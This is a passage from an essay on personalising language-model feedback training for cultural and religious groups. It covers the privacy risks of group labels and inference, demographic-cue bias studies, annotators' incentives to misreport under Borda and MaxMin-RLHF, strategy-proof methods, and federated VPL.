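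This is a good reason to collect some people's labels, but not everyone's. If 200 members of the minority volunteered and each judged one pair of replies, the standard error of their agreement rate would be about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a gap of 20 points but not one of 3. Such an audit could be biased, because volunteers may differ from those who stay silent, especially where declaring a religion is dangerous.

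### Guessing instead of asking

Instead of asking users to declare a group on a form, a developer could infer it from what they write. Users then avoid an awkward question but lose the chance to refuse to answer it. A stored guess of "atheist" could be as dangerous to a user as a declaration, even if it is wrong, and the user may never learn of it and so be unable to correct it.

A chatbot that guesses a user's religion from typed messages seems to fall outside the AI Act's definition of a biometric categorisation system, which covers sorting people by biometric data such as facial images. Article 9 of the GDPR may still apply, because it covers data "revealing" a belief and is not limited to beliefs people declare.

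Inference is also unreliable. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., 2026) tested whether different signs of the same identity have the same effect on a model. The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. The prompts signalled that the user was Black or White, and male or female, through a first name, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. To signal race, the researchers also translated prompts into African American Vernacular English.

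They measured how each cue shifted a model's answers from those it gave with no cue, and compared the pattern of shifts across prompts. The patterns for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98 when the prompts used the same kind of cue, but the correlation was only 0.66 between different cues for the same race. How a prompt signalled race therefore affected the answers more than which race it signalled.

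The cues also led to different conclusions about bias. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the model favoured Black users with at least one cue and White users with another, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. An audit using a single cue would disagree with the majority of cues about the direction of bias in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority could itself be misleading, so these figures measure inconsistency more than error.

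Tonneau and colleagues then prompted the models to predict each user's race. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, Llama and GPT-5.2 answered "Black" 99% of the time. When the only evidence was an earlier conversation, taken from Black participants in PRISM or Community Alignment, every model gave that answer less than 2% of the time. The low rate may partly reflect models declining to guess, since GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown" when it had no cue. Llama and OLMo2 instead labelled almost everyone without a cue as White.

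The guesses still predicted the models' advice better than the race in the prompt did, and they were associated with a difference of about $1,240 in the salaries that GPT-5.2 recommended. OLMo2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect produced larger racial differences in its advice than in that of either other model. So preventing a model from naming a user's group would not keep it from treating that user differently.

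The study covers two races and two genders in one country, and it tests prompted models rather than trained reward models. If cues for race disagree this much in the United States, for which models have plenty of training text, there is little reason to expect cues for smaller cultural groups to be more consistent.

### A label against an answer

Asking about the preference itself may be both less intrusive and more informative. In the earlier example of two groups that differ in how much they like religious language, the overall variance in preferences is 5, and knowing a person's label leaves 4. Suppose that the person instead answers one question, with the same random noise as in that example (a variance of 4). Combining it with what is known about the whole population leaves a variance of about

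1/(1/5 + 1/4) = 2.2.

| Answers from the user | Variance left without a label | Variance left with a label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 |
| One | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Two | 1.4 | 1.3 |

One answer from the user removes more than half of the uncertainty, while the group label alone removes a fifth. After that answer, the label adds little.

This depends on how noisy the answer is and how different the groups are. With these groups, the label would be more informative than the answer only if the noise variance exceeded about 20. But if the group averages were +4 and −4 and the variance within each group were 1, the label would leave a variance of 1, less than a single answer as noisy as the one above would leave. The example assumes that people answer honestly, that errors in different answers are independent, and that the developer knows how preferences vary across the population.

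The user's answer must also be about the preference the developer wants to predict. An answer about religious language is little help in predicting how a person wants to discuss marriage or money, whereas a group label could slightly improve guesses about all three. A developer who cares about many topics would need to ask many questions or use a method such as VPL, which learns which preferences tend to occur together.

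Anyone who can read a user's record of choices can infer the user's group with some confidence, even if the user has never declared it. In the bereavement example, where group B makes up 20% of the population, a user who chooses the spiritual reply once has a 69% chance of belonging to group B. After two such choices, the chance is 95%.

### When people have a reason to misreport

Both labels and answers can be false, and some training methods reward people for lying. Pooled reward models rank replies by their Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note the well-known result that voters can gain under this rule by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 100 annotators compare every pair of three replies to the bereaved user, which offer secular comfort, spiritual comfort or both. Of these annotators, 55 rank the secular reply first, the combined reply second and the spiritual reply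 last. The other 45 rank the combined reply first, the secular reply second and the spiritual reply last.

Suppose 100 people compare the three replies. If everyone is honest, 55 prefer the secular reply to the combined one, 45 prefer the combined reply to the secular one, and all 100 rank the spiritual reply last. The secular reply then has the highest Borda count. If 11 of the 45 pretend to prefer the spiritual reply to the secular one, the secular reply wins only 89% of its comparisons with the spiritual reply, and the combined reply, which those 11 like best, has the highest Borda count instead.

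Training for the worst-off group creates other incentives. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for MaxMin-RLHF with two annotators and two replies. The example assumes enough data to estimate the reported rewards perfectly and ignores the KL penalty.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator's real reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
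| First annotator's reported reward | 0 | 0.75 |
| Second annotator's reward | 0.5 | 0.375 |

With honest reports, the lower of the two rewards is 0.5 for reply 1 and 0.375 for reply 2, so the method chooses reply 1. If the first annotator pretends that reply 1 is worthless, that reply's lower reward falls to 0 and the method chooses reply 2. The first annotator gains 0.25 and the honest second annotator loses 0.125.

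Where training uses declared labels, people can also falsely claim to belong to a favoured group. Suppose 800 annotators belong to group A and 200 to group B, and the two groups have equal weight. Each person in group B then has four times the influence of a person in group A. If more than 200 members of group A signed up as group B, most choices recorded for group B would favour the secular reply, and its real members would lose the protection the method was meant to give them. In a community with ten annotators, eleven people signing up falsely would be enough. A false label given when someone uses the model is much less harmful, because it changes only the replies that person receives.

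### What honesty costs

A method is strategy-proof if no annotator can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, the average welfare under such a method can be as low as 1/k of the best possible. The proof relies on the classic result that, with three or more options, a strategy-proof voting rule must always follow one fixed voter, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among rules of these kinds.

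To see the drawback, suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite reply, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all ten value another reply at just under 1. Following any one annotator gives a total value of about 1, while choosing the reply they all value gives almost 10.

They also propose a method that is nearly strategy-proof under extra assumptions about which policies are available. It estimates how much weight each annotator puts on each feature of a reply, then uses the median weight, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. Annotators cannot move the median by overstating a weight that is already above it. But if 80% of annotators belong to group A, the median weight on religious comfort will normally be one that a member of group A holds, so a minority has little influence even when it answers honestly.

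Another option is a random dictatorship, which answers each question as a randomly chosen person would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it is strategy-proof in their setting, but that its average welfare can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible. The worst cases arise when a few people feel strongly and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. The welfare loss was limited on four sets of real choices, including those of 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment. In the bereavement example, a random dictatorship amounts to the distributional policy described earlier, which serves fewer people than always giving the secular reply.

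Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that pooled training is not open to manipulation when annotators choose with perfect consistency and the questions in training match those in use. The pooled model then affects people's welfare as it would if their votes set the odds on each question separately, so a false vote only makes the voter's preferred answer less likely. This result applies to a model that chooses between two replies in proportion to the votes. A policy tuned hard to give the highest-scoring of many replies is closer to the Borda example, in which a lie about one pair changes the winner of another.

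All of this shows what annotators could gain, but not how often they try to gain it. A paid annotator who compares replies for an hour rarely knows how others will choose or which model the data will help train. Organised groups that care about a chatbot's answers on religion or politics are a more plausible threat, particularly if a method is advertised as giving extra weight to small groups.

### Partial remedies

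An optional, editable profile meets most of the objections to a compulsory form. People could describe themselves in their own words, name several identities, limit a label to one conversation or delete it. Deleting it should also remove anything the system derived from it, such as a stored preference vector. However, leaving the profile blank can still reveal something about a user's identity. Suppose that 90% of a country's users are religious, that 80% of them say so, and that no secular user fills in the profile. A user who leaves it blank then has a 36% chance of being secular, compared with 10% for users in general.

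Developers could keep group labels only for audits, in a store that the chatbot cannot read. They could then check whether the chatbot serves any group badly without using anyone's religion to shape its replies. Badly served users would not get better replies until the developers acted on the findings, and the labels could still leak.

MaxMin-RLHF shows that a developer can also find groups from people's choices, without declared labels. Nobody has to pick a category, and impostors cannot join a group just by claiming to belong. But the groups are unnamed. If a method finds two clusters and neither corresponds to a religious minority, a model could do well for both clusters and still serve that minority poorly. A developer would still need some declared labels to check for this.

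Federated learning addresses exposure by training on each user's choices on their own device and sending the changes to the model's parameters, instead of the choices, to a central server. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this to VPL. A plain federated version suffered from posterior collapse because each device had too few choices to show how its user's preferences compared with those of others. The paper replaces the standard prior with a mixture of other users' preference distributions. Each device learns which of those users to give more weight, and an additional loss pushes clusters of users apart.

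They tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Half of the simulated users had only comparisons about helpfulness and half had only comparisons about harmlessness, so the experiment had no cultural groups. GPT-4o judged how often each tuned model's replies beat those of an untuned one. These are the results for Gemma-2B with 100 users:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
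| Federated DPO, one model for everyone | 41% | 75% |
| Plain federated VPL | 53% | 80% |
| Federated VPL with the new prior and loss | 60% | 92% |

In a separate test with users who were not involved in training, the full method won 63% of comparisons on helpfulness and 91% on harmlessness, compared with 49% and 75% for plain federated VPL. It also still clearly outperformed a method with a single shared reward model when one kind of user made up only 20% of the population.

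The privacy is incomplete because each device sends the server, along with its model updates, the mean and variance of its user's preference vector, a total of 64 numbers. The server sorts users into clusters by these means and sends the means and variances to other devices to use as their prior. The algorithm does not add the random noise that differential privacy requires to limit what these summaries reveal about any one person. In the experiment, the clusters separated people who wanted helpfulness from people who wanted harmlessness. If the main difference between users were religious, the same step could sort them by religion, and the server would hold the result even though no user had declared a religion or sent the server any of their choices.
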